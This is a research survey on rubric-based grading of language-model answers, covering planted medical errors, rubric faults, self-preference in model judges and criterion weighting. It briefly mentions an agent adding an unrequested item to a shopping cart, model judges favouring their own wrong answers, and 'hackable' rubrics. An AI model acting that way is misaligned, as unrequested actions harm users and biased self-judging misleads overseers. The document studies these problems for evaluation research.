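Comparing generated rubrics with human-written ones can't reveal what both leave out. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics more directly by scoring correct and incorrect medical answers under the same rubric and checking whether the score changed.

They began with MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have one correct answer and one false but plausible answer. Many of the correct answers referred to a particular study, with phrases such as "our findings", and the false ones rarely did. Farrow and colleagues removed these questions so that judges couldn't use the difference as a clue, which left 490. They compared three kinds of rubric:

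- a generic one with 12 criteria, written by hand and used for every question
- rubrics averaging about eight criteria from OpenRubrics, a small model trained to write broad principles for each prompt
- rubrics averaging about 29 criteria from the RubricHub pipeline, which name specific facts

The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, in percent, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | Generic | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
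|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 62.6 | 78.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.9 | 65.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 66.9 | 82.6 |

The choice of judge mattered a lot with the generic rubric but little with specific criteria, because those supplied the facts. One generic criterion requires the response to be medically accurate, and GPT-4.1 had enough medical knowledge to apply it. As a result, GPT-4.1 did considerably better with the generic rubric than with OpenRubrics' criteria, even though OpenRubrics had written a new rubric for each question. But on the hardest 40% of the questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped to 64.1% with the generic rubric and stayed at 79.2% with RubricHub's. Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the generic rubric fell to 39.7% on those questions, which means it chose the false answer more often than the correct one.

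To confirm that the specific facts made the difference, Farrow and colleagues removed every RubricHub criterion that a grader could settle by looking something up. These made up 79% of the criteria on the hardest questions. Without them, GPT-4.1's accuracy on those questions fell from 79.2% to 66.2%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, 73% of the specific criteria were met by neither the correct answer nor the false one, which suggests that RubricHub's criteria include many details that a good answer doesn't need.

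RubricHub also had an unusual advantage, because its rubric writer was given most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checked whether each answer agreed with the abstract did almost as well as the full rubrics. The result shows how good criteria can be when the writer has the relevant facts, which most rubric writers lack.

### How the planted errors worked

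In their main experiment, Farrow and colleagues started with answers by o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and planted one error in each copy. They drew up 13 types of error from the medical literature and revised them with clinicians. Each planted error went through the same steps:

1. Two models independently decided which types of error could apply to an answer. A wrong dose, for example, is possible only if the answer mentions a drug. Both models had to agree.
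2. A third model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, added one error of the chosen type without seeing the rubric, and left the rest of the answer as it was.
3. A program checked that the edit was small enough. For a wrong dose, the model could delete at most six tokens and write at most six.
4. Another model checked that the error was present, could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. Edits that failed got one more attempt.

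The judge then scored the original and the edited answer separately with the benchmark's own rubric.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubrics | Original scored higher | Same score | Edited answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | A model | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the planted error most often left the score unchanged. HealthBench's rubrics did best, but they penalized the edited answer in fewer than a third of pairs, and even that may overstate how often they detected the error. The edited answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, and many of these results probably come from inconsistent judging, since a planted error shouldn't improve an answer. Inconsistent judging would lower the edited answer's score about as often as it raised it,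 so HealthBench's rubrics may have detected the error in only about 20% of pairs.

Some of the ties are justified, because not every planted error matters to a patient. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and one pharmacist) check 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table compares the reviewers' answers with the HealthBench scores for each type of error. The last column is based on only 18 reviews per type.

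| Planted error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Reviews saying it could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 55 | 73% | 24% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 61% | 34% | 94% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 44 | 57% | 39% | 94% |
| Urges emergency care for a minor problem | 103 | 47% | 42% | 72% |
| Leaves out a necessary step | 226 | 34% | 56% | 94% |
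| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31% | 56% | 78% |
| Applies a finding too broadly | 211 | 20% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 20% | 68% | 100% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 42 | 19% | 67% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 436 | 19% | 66% | 50% |
| Unjustified confidence | 73 | 18% | 73% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 228 | 16% | 72% | 100% |
| Fails to ask for needed information | 6 | 0% | 67% | 56% |

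Invented evidence is the most debatable type of planted error. In one pair, the error attributed a correct figure on hair transplants to a nonexistent study of 15,000 cases. A doctor thought this could persuade a patient to have the surgery, while a physiotherapist thought it changed nothing about the patient's care. Invented evidence is also the most common type, so it strongly affects the overall share of ties.

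According to every review, wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, yet about 70% of these errors left the score unchanged, so doubts about clinical relevance don't explain the result. Whether the rubric caught an error depended more on whether the error affected the main advice than on how dangerous it was. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will certainly think of whether the answer sends the patient to a hospital, but is unlikely to write a criterion for every number that an answer might mention in passing.

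A tie can also mean that the rubric had the right criterion but the judge misapplied it. But when Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 as judges, using errors planted by another model, ties were still the most common result. Counting ties as half, the original answer scored higher 61% of the time with criteria written for the particular question and 54% of the time with criteria shared across questions. Adding criteria unrelated to the error did not help.

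Physicians wrote two of the three sets of rubrics, so the problem clearly isn't limited to generated criteria. People also leave out errors they can't foresee. The study can't show whether models leave out more. LiveMedBench's generated rubrics did worse than HealthBench's and better than HealthBench Professional's, but the questions differ, and HealthBench Professional averages only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same planted errors with both kinds of rubric.

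### Checking for errors the rubric missed

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways of catching more of these errors. One was to turn the 13 error types into criteria, which caught 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the unnecessary emergency referrals and 62% of the wrong treatments in a sample of HealthBench answers. But the rubric now described exactly the errors that the researchers had planted. The judge also flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.

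The other method checked the answer's claims against search results, without a rubric. The test used 380 pairs in which the original and edited answers had received the same score. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these may be real mistakes by o3, and the number of false alarms is unknown.

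### How often reviewers find a missing criterion

A person can look for gaps in a rubric by reading it alongside its prompt, even without another rubric or a planted error to compare against. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts do this for 85 rubrics from five sources. The experts described the faults they found and refined their categories over several rounds until no new ones appeared, ending with eight. The last two columns show the share of human-written and generated rubrics with each fault.

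| Fault | Meaning | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without defining them | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Asks the judge to check facts without supplying them | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | Has no criterion for a checkable requirement that the prompt implies | 47% | 37% |
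| Hackable | Lets a poor response reach a top score easily | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to responses of different quality | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26% | 23% |

The human-written rubrics had missing criteria more often than the generated ones, at 47% against 37%. They were also much more likely to be misaligned or rigid, which is the opposite of the pattern in the RubricBench ratings. The percentages appear to come from only about 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so the difference in missing criteria could easily be due to chance. The rubrics also came from different datasets. Some of the human-written ones were for long research tasks, which have more requirements to miss, and a rubric counted as having the fault whether it missed one requirement or ten. The fault is therefore common in both groups, but the comparison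 doesn't establish which group has it more.

A missing criterion is also hard to find by reviewing a rubric line by line, because every criterion that is there can be sound. *Are We Grading Properly?* later applied *RIFT*'s categories to medical benchmarks, separating faults in a single criterion from faults in the rubric as a whole. Missing criteria belong to the second group.

Models are not yet reliable at this kind of review. Qi and colleagues had two models check for the eight faults in 50 other rubrics that people had already labeled. For missing criteria, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.69 and Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 0.45. Flagging every rubric as missing criteria would score 0.57 if 40% of them had that fault.

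### Three kinds of omission

Some missing criteria are requirements that the prompt implies. Anyone who reads the savings question carefully can see that it lacks an interest rate, so the rubric writer didn't need a reference answer or special knowledge. It needed to question whether the user's request made sense as written. A careful reviewer can find such an omission by reading the prompt and the rubric together. (Whether models tend to overlook the same requirements when they write responses is a separate question.)

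In other cases, the model writing the rubric lacks a fact. It may require an answer to give the result of a study or the legal basis of a claim, but be unable to specify the correct one. Its criterion will then either accept wrong answers as well as right ones or rely on the judge's knowledge. A reference answer, a retrieved document or an expert can supply the fact, as the abstracts did for RubricHub.

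Generated criteria also leave out errors that are too specific to anticipate. However much a rubric writer knew about hair transplants, it would have no reason to write a criterion against one particular nonexistent study. It would also have no reason to anticipate the agent that put a coolant sensor in a shopping cart when the user had only asked about shipping. A broad criterion against invented evidence or unrequested actions would cover these cases, but the judge would still have to find the error by examining the response, for example by checking its claims against outside sources.

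The same mistake can fall into different categories depending on the prompt. If a user asks how much acetaminophen is safe to take, the correct dose is an obvious criterion, and a rubric writer that leaves it out probably doesn't know it. If the user asks about back pain and the answer mentions acetaminophen, few rubric writers would think to specify the dose. The false claim about reheating rice falls between these two cases, because the user didn't ask about rice left out overnight, but a food-safety specialist might well have heard the claim and written a criterion against it.

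## Whether omissions match the rubric writer's own weaknesses

In RubricBench's savings example, the rubric writer overlooked the missing interest rate. A model that overlooks this when writing a rubric might also overlook it when answering, and guess a rate. Its rubrics would then be worst at catching its own errors, which is a problem for developers who use the same model to write rubrics and to produce the responses being graded.

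A dimension here is any single requirement that a response can meet or fail. The hypothesis is that a model is more likely to omit a dimension from its rubrics if its own responses fail on that dimension, even after controlling for the dimension's difficulty.

The condition about difficulty is necessary because some requirements are hard for every model. If most models fail a requirement and most rubric writers overlook it, each model's failures and omissions will coincide even if no model has a blind spot of its own. Other requirements, such as an exact word count, can be hard to meet but easy to think of, so they should produce many failures but few omissions.

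### Why failures and omissions might coincide, and why they might not

A rubric's omissions may match its writer's own weaknesses because the same gap can cause both. A model that believes reheating makes old rice safe may say so in an answer, and it has no reason to write a criterion against that claim. The gap can also be in what the model prioritizes. A model that seldom questions a user's premise will tend to accept it both when answering and when writing a rubric.

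*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes this argument about agents that write software and then test it. If an agent misreads the specification, its code and tests can agree and both be wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first, as it could by looking at the code. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread the specification in the same way because they were trained on the same data. The paper leaves open how much of the problem remains when the copies work separately.

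The argument against a match is that a rubric writer only has to know that a requirement exists, while a response has to meet it. A model can write the criterion "Stays under 150 words" and then produce 180 words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the correct algorithm for a problem but can't carry it out. *PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap on a simple task in which the model had to work out which of three options was best and then choose it. Even when its reasoning identified the best option, Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 42% of the time. This is a small model, and the gap may be narrower in current ones.

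Another result is ambiguous, although it looks like stronger support for the argument against. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Since the information was present inside the model, its rubrics might cover hazards that its answers miss. But the information may not reach the rubrics either, in which case they would omit the same hazards.

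Models also leave out things they know. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter, and asked them both to list every word that fit and to judge each word separately. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged words separately and 0.48 when it listed them. Models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as code, so they had understood it. If rubric writers omit criteria for the same reason, their omissions should be spread across both their strengths and weaknesses.

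The models in that experiment answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the difference between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008 for GPT-5.1. Reasoning helped less consistently when models had to write tests for code, where they have no simple rule to apply to a list. It narrowed the gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for a Claude Opus model but didn't help GPT-5.1. Writing a rubric is more like writing tests, because the model has to work out the requirements from the prompt.

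### The closest evidence, from software tests

No published study appears to measure both a model's own failures and the omissions in its rubrics on the same prompts. The closest work is on software tests, which resemble rubrics because each test checks one thing a program should do.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification alone. It then ran each model's tests on a correct program written by a person and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

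| Model | Test sets that passed the correct program | Test sets that failed the model's own wrong programs | Repositories with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Claude Fable 5's tests let through about 87% of its own wrong programs but only 56% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6's results have the same pattern, at 49% and 30%. A misreading shared by the program and the tests would produce this pattern, because the tests would expect the program's wrong behavior. However, the other two models don't show it clearly, the numbers of repositories are very small, and the two percentages for each model come from different sets of repositories. Claude Fable 5's tests rejected 13.0% of its wrong programs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 29%.

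The study also doesn't compare how well each model's tests catch other models' mistakes, which is the comparison that matters most. Claude Fable 5 rarely fails, so its remaining errors may be subtle enough to pass anyone's tests.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) helps to separate omissions from wrong expectations. Models passed their own tests more often than the official ones, by up to 40% when they wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, but by at most 5% when a correct program supplied the outputs. Most of the advantage therefore came from wrong expected outputs rather than from leaving out revealing inputs, which is the equivalent of omitting criteria from a rubric.

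Chen, Chen and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between model families, although the researchers didn't design the study for this. They collected 2,464 programs by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, of which 904 were wrong, and had Qwen, Llama and Mistral models write tests for the same problems. Many of the tests specified the wrong output, so the researchers replaced those values with the output of a correct program, which left only the inputs as the models' own work. Among the test sets that were usable after this repair, Qwen2.5-14B's caught 94.6% of the wrong programs, and those by two Llama models and a Mistral model caught at least 94%.

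Qwen's inputs therefore exposed errors from its own family about as well as the other models' inputs did. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because the problems were short programming exercises and one revealing input is enough to catch a program with several faults, while a rubric usually needs a separate criterion for each fault.

Some omissions in tests are common to many writers. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests by four models. The models covered boundary cases that they could infer directly but struggled with others. They also concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual ones, as human testers do. Overlooking an unusual input is therefore weak evidence of a particular model's weaknesses.

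### Whether each model has its own idea of quality

If each model has its own criteria for a good response, it might also have its own blind spots. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested whether models' criteria differ, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote criteria for four datasets covering dialogue, instruction following, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models then scored existing responses. Siro and colleagues conclude that the criteria are consistent within a model but fragmented across models.

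The evidence for consistency comes from having each model score the same responses twice with its own criteria, once with worked examples and once without. Averaged over all models and datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time. When the models used human-written criteria, the two sets agreed 71% of the time, so the models were no more consistent with their own criteria.

To test whether criteria transfer between models, Siro and colleagues had all the models apply GPT-4o's and Llama's criteria. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores and around 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The correlation on dialogue was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. It never exceeded 0.2 on biomedical summaries.

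In their survey, Chen, Han and colleagues conclude from these results that developers shouldn't use one rubric with every model. That is too strong, given how well the dialogue criteria transferred. The poor results on biomedical summaries may also be due more to the task than to who wrote the criteria, since even when the models used human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30.

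In GER-Eval, GPT-4o's list of criteria for dialogue included creativity, depth, politeness and humor, none of which appeared on Llama's list. Llama's list included fluency and contextual understanding, which GPT-4o's lacked. The two models therefore omitted different things, as the hypothesis requires. But the study is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because it didn't grade the models' own replies to check whether Llama's are less creative or funny than GPT-4o's.

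### Why accepting an error differs from omitting a criterion

The best-controlled evidence that models have trouble with their own errors comes from a study of models as judges. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

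All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. If a judge accepted other models' wrong answers 60% of the time, it would accept its own 78% of the time at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher.

In a second test, Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing the wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error. A possible explanation for the first result is therefore that the judge makes the same mistake twice, as with GPT-5 and its own programs. This is the kind of shared cause the hypothesis proposes.

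But judging answers and writing rubrics are different tasks, and a model could do badly at one and well at the other. A judge errs by accepting a wrong answer it can see, while a rubric writer may see no response at all and errs by leaving out a requirement. A model might misread a shadow on an X-ray every time and still write the criterion "Correctly identifies whether the lung has collapsed". The rubric would then cover that requirement, and the error would pass only if the judge misread the X-ray too.

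Jin and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes devise a check that exposes its own error. When a second attempt gave a different answer, they had the model name a visual detail that would distinguish the two answers, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The model needed the conflicting answers to know what to check, and a rubric writer that sees only the prompt has no answers to compare.

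Self-preference is also a separate effect, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the criteria or whether there are any. Pombal and colleagues found it both with criteria that programs could check and with criteria written by physicians. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and seven still favored their own when they had no criteria. It isn't universal, though. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers against a rubric, and each scored the other's answers slightly higher than its own. The paper tested only one model per family, so its result doesn't rule out the bias elsewhere.

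Changing the judge can reduce self-preference, and changing the rubric writer can add a missing criterion, but neither change fixes the other problem.

Only one of the studies here measures writing bias and judging bias separately. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for a translation test, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text. An independent program scored the translations, so any advantage for the writer had to come from the texts. In rankings of the three models, each model averaged between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the models also acted as judges, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

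Xu and colleagues argue that part of the writing bias arises because models avoid writing texts they can't translate well. When a model had to supply a translation along with each text, its translation scores improved. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while Claude's fell only from 4.1 to 3.9. This is the most relevant evidence for the hypothesis, because avoiding one's own weak points is close to what it predicts for rubrics. But the texts may have become easier for every model. Many of Gemini's texts also broke down into repetition, which is unlikely to happen when a model writes criteria in English.

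Models clearly repeat their own errors when they judge outputs, and they sometimes build the same errors into tests. It is plausible that they also leave requirements they fail to meet themselves out of the rubrics they write, but the evidence has not yet established this.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs a list of dimensions for each prompt that doesn't come from any of the models in the test. Zhang and colleagues' human-written criteria for RubricBench could be a starting point. Experts should add any failures they find by reading responses, since people omit requirements too. The test would then have four steps:

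1. Each model answers every prompt several times. People or programs, but not the models themselves, decide which dimensions its answers fail, because a model that accepts its own errors would hide the failures that the test needs to find.
2. Each model writes several rubrics for every prompt, in a fresh context that contains none of its answers.
3. People who don't know which model wrote a rubric check which dimensions it covers. They record a criterion that is vague or factually wrong separately from one that is missing.
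4. For each dimension that a model omitted, the researchers ask it directly whether a good answer has to meet that requirement.

The fresh context in the second step matters because a model can copy mistakes from what it has just read. According to *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests a model writes after seeing faulty code catch significantly fewer faults than tests it writes independently. A rubric writer that had just answered the prompt might likewise repeat the errors in its answer, and the experiment would then overstate the effect of its underlying weaknesses.

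In an invented example, model A fails 80 of 200 dimensions and passes the other 120. Its rubrics omit 48 of the 80 it fails (60%) and 36 of the 120 it passes (30%). Model A omits the dimensions it fails twice as often as those it passes, but this alone can't show whether the cause is model A's own weaknesses or something about the dimensions themselves.

Now suppose that model B passes all 80 of the dimensions that model A fails. The table shows two possible results for its rubrics.

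| Dimensions | Omitted by A | Omitted by B, if the omissions are specific to A | Omitted by B, if the dimensions are hard to think of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that A fails | 48 (60%) | 25 (31%) | 46 (58%) |
| 120 that A passes | 36 (30%) | 36 (30%) | 36 (30%) |

If B omits 25 of the 80, they are about as easy for B to identify as the other 120, and A's extra omissions are specific to A. If B omits 46, it misses nearly as many as A does, so the dimensions are hard to identify even for a model that can meet them in its own answers.

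The second row is needed to avoid a different mistake. If B omitted 25 of the 80 dimensions but only 8 of the 120, B would be a better rubric writer than A in general, and the 80 would still be much harder than the rest. Comparing only B's 25 with A's 48 would wrongly suggest that A had a special weakness on the 80.

With 80 dimensions, the researchers could easily detect the difference between 48 and 25. The difference between 48 and 46 would be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction, so they could rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the dimensions came from the same few prompts.

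A stronger design would use more models and also include dimensions that B fails and A passes. If the hypothesis is right, each model should omit more of the dimensions that it fails itself. Jin and colleagues' method of analysis would suit this well. Adapted to omissions, it becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{md}}{1-p_{md}} = a_m + b_d + \beta f_{md}$$

where $p_{md}$ is the probability that model $m$ omits dimension $d$, and $f_{md}$ is 1 if the model's own responses fail that dimension and 0 if they don't. The term $a_m$ allows for models that omit more in general, for example because they write short rubrics. The term $b_d$ allows for dimensions that every model tends to omit. What remains is $\beta$, the extra tendency of a model to omit what it fails. The hypothesis predicts that $\beta$ is above zero.

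The direct question in the fourth step would help explain a positive result. Suppose a model's rubric never mentioned that the savings answer needs an interest rate. If the model replies that a rate is needed, it had the knowledge and didn't use it, so prompting it to reason longer or write several drafts might help. If it replies that no rate is needed, the gap is in its knowledge or values, and more drafts are unlikely to fix it.

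### Whether a writer from another model family helps

If omissions are specific to the writer, a developer can have a model from another family write a second rubric and merge the two. This helps more when the two models omit different dimensions. In the invented example, the merged rubric would lack at most 25 of the 80 dimensions in the first case, because B's rubric covers the other 55. In the second case, it could still lack as many as 46.

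Models from different companies share much of their training data and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. After accounting for features such as size, this agreement was only about 2 to 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company than for models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. If omissions follow the same pattern, developers may gain less independence than they expect by replacing one leading model with another.

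*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably exaggerate how similar the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so an unexpected event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters' errors would be correlated for this reason too.

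Other evidence suggests that writers do differ. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), eight models wrote questions about indirect or playful Chinese comments, then answered one another's questions. Most models scored above 89% on Qwen's questions, but several scored below 50% on Llama's. The paper concludes that different writers reveal different misunderstandings, although some of Llama's questions may be hard because they are badly written.

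*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compared rubrics written by different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of images and agreed with people 75.9% of the time without a rubric. Agreement was 77.5% with a rubric by Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one by GPT-5 and 79.2% with one by Gemini itself. Rubrics from other model families were therefore usable and only slightly less effective than Gemini's own. But average agreement is weak evidence about omissions, and the rubric writers hadn't made the images, so the comparison couldn't test whether models leave out of their rubrics what they do badly themselves.

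A developer can also keep the same writer and show it responses from several models. Hasanbeig and colleagues did this to repair generated rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks, using responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. (They count these as three families, though the first two are both from OpenAI.) The responses prompted repairs on 20 tasks where a single response from GPT-5.6 Sol had revealed no problem. Where the three models' responses led to a repair, the share of required fixes that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on a single response brought no such gain.

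AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made.

A second model should write its own rubric before it sees the first one. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that models detected wrongly added items in a list six to seven times as often as missing ones, so a model that only reviews a finished rubric will probably remove bad criteria more reliably than it adds missing ones. Using a model from another family for the second rubric is an easy precaution, but both models may still overlook the same requirement.

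## Filtering, weighting and learning criteria

Merging rubrics from several writers adds criteria, but not all of them help. Some repeat others in different words, some are so broad that nearly every response meets them, and some reward the wrong thing. Developers can remove these by testing criteria on sample responses. If they have preference labels, they can also learn which criteria tend to favor the responses people prefer.

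### Splitting criteria that too many responses meet

Shen and colleagues call their method Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It needs no preference labels and works on one prompt at a time:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses. The rubric writer reads the prompt and all eight responses, then proposes a list of criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones.
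3. A misalignment filter removes criteria that favor responses by Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over responses by GPT-4o. A language model also removes criteria that largely repeat or contradict others.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the number of rejected proposals passes 15. By then the writer is mostly producing repeats and errors.
5. A formula sets the weights, so that several criteria about nearly the same thing don't dominate the score.

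The writer splits a criterion that most responses meet because it doesn't show how those responses differ. For example, seven of eight answers to the rice question might meet "Explains how to store the rice safely". The writer could split this into "Says to refrigerate the rice within two hours" and "Suggests shallow containers so that the rice cools faster". The broad criterion stays on the list unless the redundancy check removes it.

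This rule treats a requirement as too coarse if every competent response meets it, even when the requirement is essential, and splitting it may yield only trivial criteria. Shen and colleagues warn that the narrower criteria can track stylistic quirks of the eight samples, and they rely on the redundancy check and the stopping rule to limit this. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 in three rounds and then leveled off.

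### How much each criterion should count

The method's weights come from a bound on the probability that the rubric picks the wrong response. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first of two responses is better and −1 if the second is better, and let $\hat{Y}_k$ be the verdict of criterion $k$ on the same scale. Shen and colleagues assume that each criterion favors the better response on average, so the mean of $\hat{Y}_k$ is $\mu_k Y$ with $\mu_k > 0$. They call $\mu_k$ the criterion's edge. If there are no ties, a criterion with an edge of 0.2 is right 60% of the time.

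The rest of the verdict, $\hat{Y}_k - \mu_k Y$, is noise. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each criterion's noise and the covariances between criteria, which are large when two criteria tend to err together. Shen and colleagues also assume that extreme noise is rare and that no two criteria are perfectly correlated. If the noise behaves the same way whichever response is better, then

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^{T}\Sigma w}\right)$$

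where $w$ is the list of weights. The bound falls as the fraction $(w\cdot\mu)^2/(w^{T}\Sigma w)$ rises, so this is the quantity to maximize. Splitting is meant to add criteria with a positive edge, which raises the numerator, and the misalignment filter is meant to remove criteria with a negative one. Removing near-duplicates keeps the denominator down.

The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but estimating the edges $\mu$ requires labels. $\Sigma$, which captures the correlations between criteria, can be estimated from unlabeled responses. Shen and colleagues therefore use $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This method, called whitening, converts the criteria into uncorrelated scores with equal variance and weights them equally.

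Suppose a rubric has three criteria, each with an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1. Two of them are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both.

| Weighting | Weights | $(w\cdot\mu)^2/(w^{T}\Sigma w)$ | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 / 4.8 = 0.075 | 0.963 |
| Whitened | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 0.24 / 3 = 0.080 | 0.961 |
| Optimal | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 0.169 / 2.05 = 0.082 | 0.960 |

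With equal weights, $w\cdot\mu$ is 0.6, and the denominator is the sum of the three variances plus twice 0.9. Whitening achieves about 70% of the possible improvement, but the possible improvement is small. If the noise were normally distributed, the actual error rates would be 39.2%, 38.9% and 38.7%.

The bound is about 0.96 in every row, so it guarantees only that the rubric is wrong no more than 96% of the time, although each criterion alone is wrong only 40% of the time. Bringing the bound below 0.5 would take 35 independent criteria, each with an edge of 0.2. If every pair of criteria had a correlation of just 0.1, no number of criteria would be enough, because the fraction could not exceed 0.4 and the bound could not fall below 0.82. The formula is useful for deciding which criteria to add, remove or discount, but it guarantees very little about a rubric of realistic size.

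Whitening can also make a rubric worse. If the two correlated criteria each had an edge of 0.4 and the independent one had none, equal weights would give 0.133 and whitened weights only 0.112. Two overlapping criteria about food safety may well matter more than an unrelated one about word count, and whitening can't adjust for this because it uses no labels. The correlations are also hard to estimate. Eight sample responses would be too few for 20 criteria, because the estimated matrix would have no inverse.

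### Gains on JudgeBench and PPE

The table shows preference accuracy in percent. *Chasing the Tail* is an earlier method that refines criteria by comparing pairs of high-quality responses.

| Criteria | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
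| Decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Decomposition, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered all four scores, so the refinement matters. Whitened weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points. That is only about a dozen of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, but on PPE's 10,200 pairs the difference is too large to be chance.

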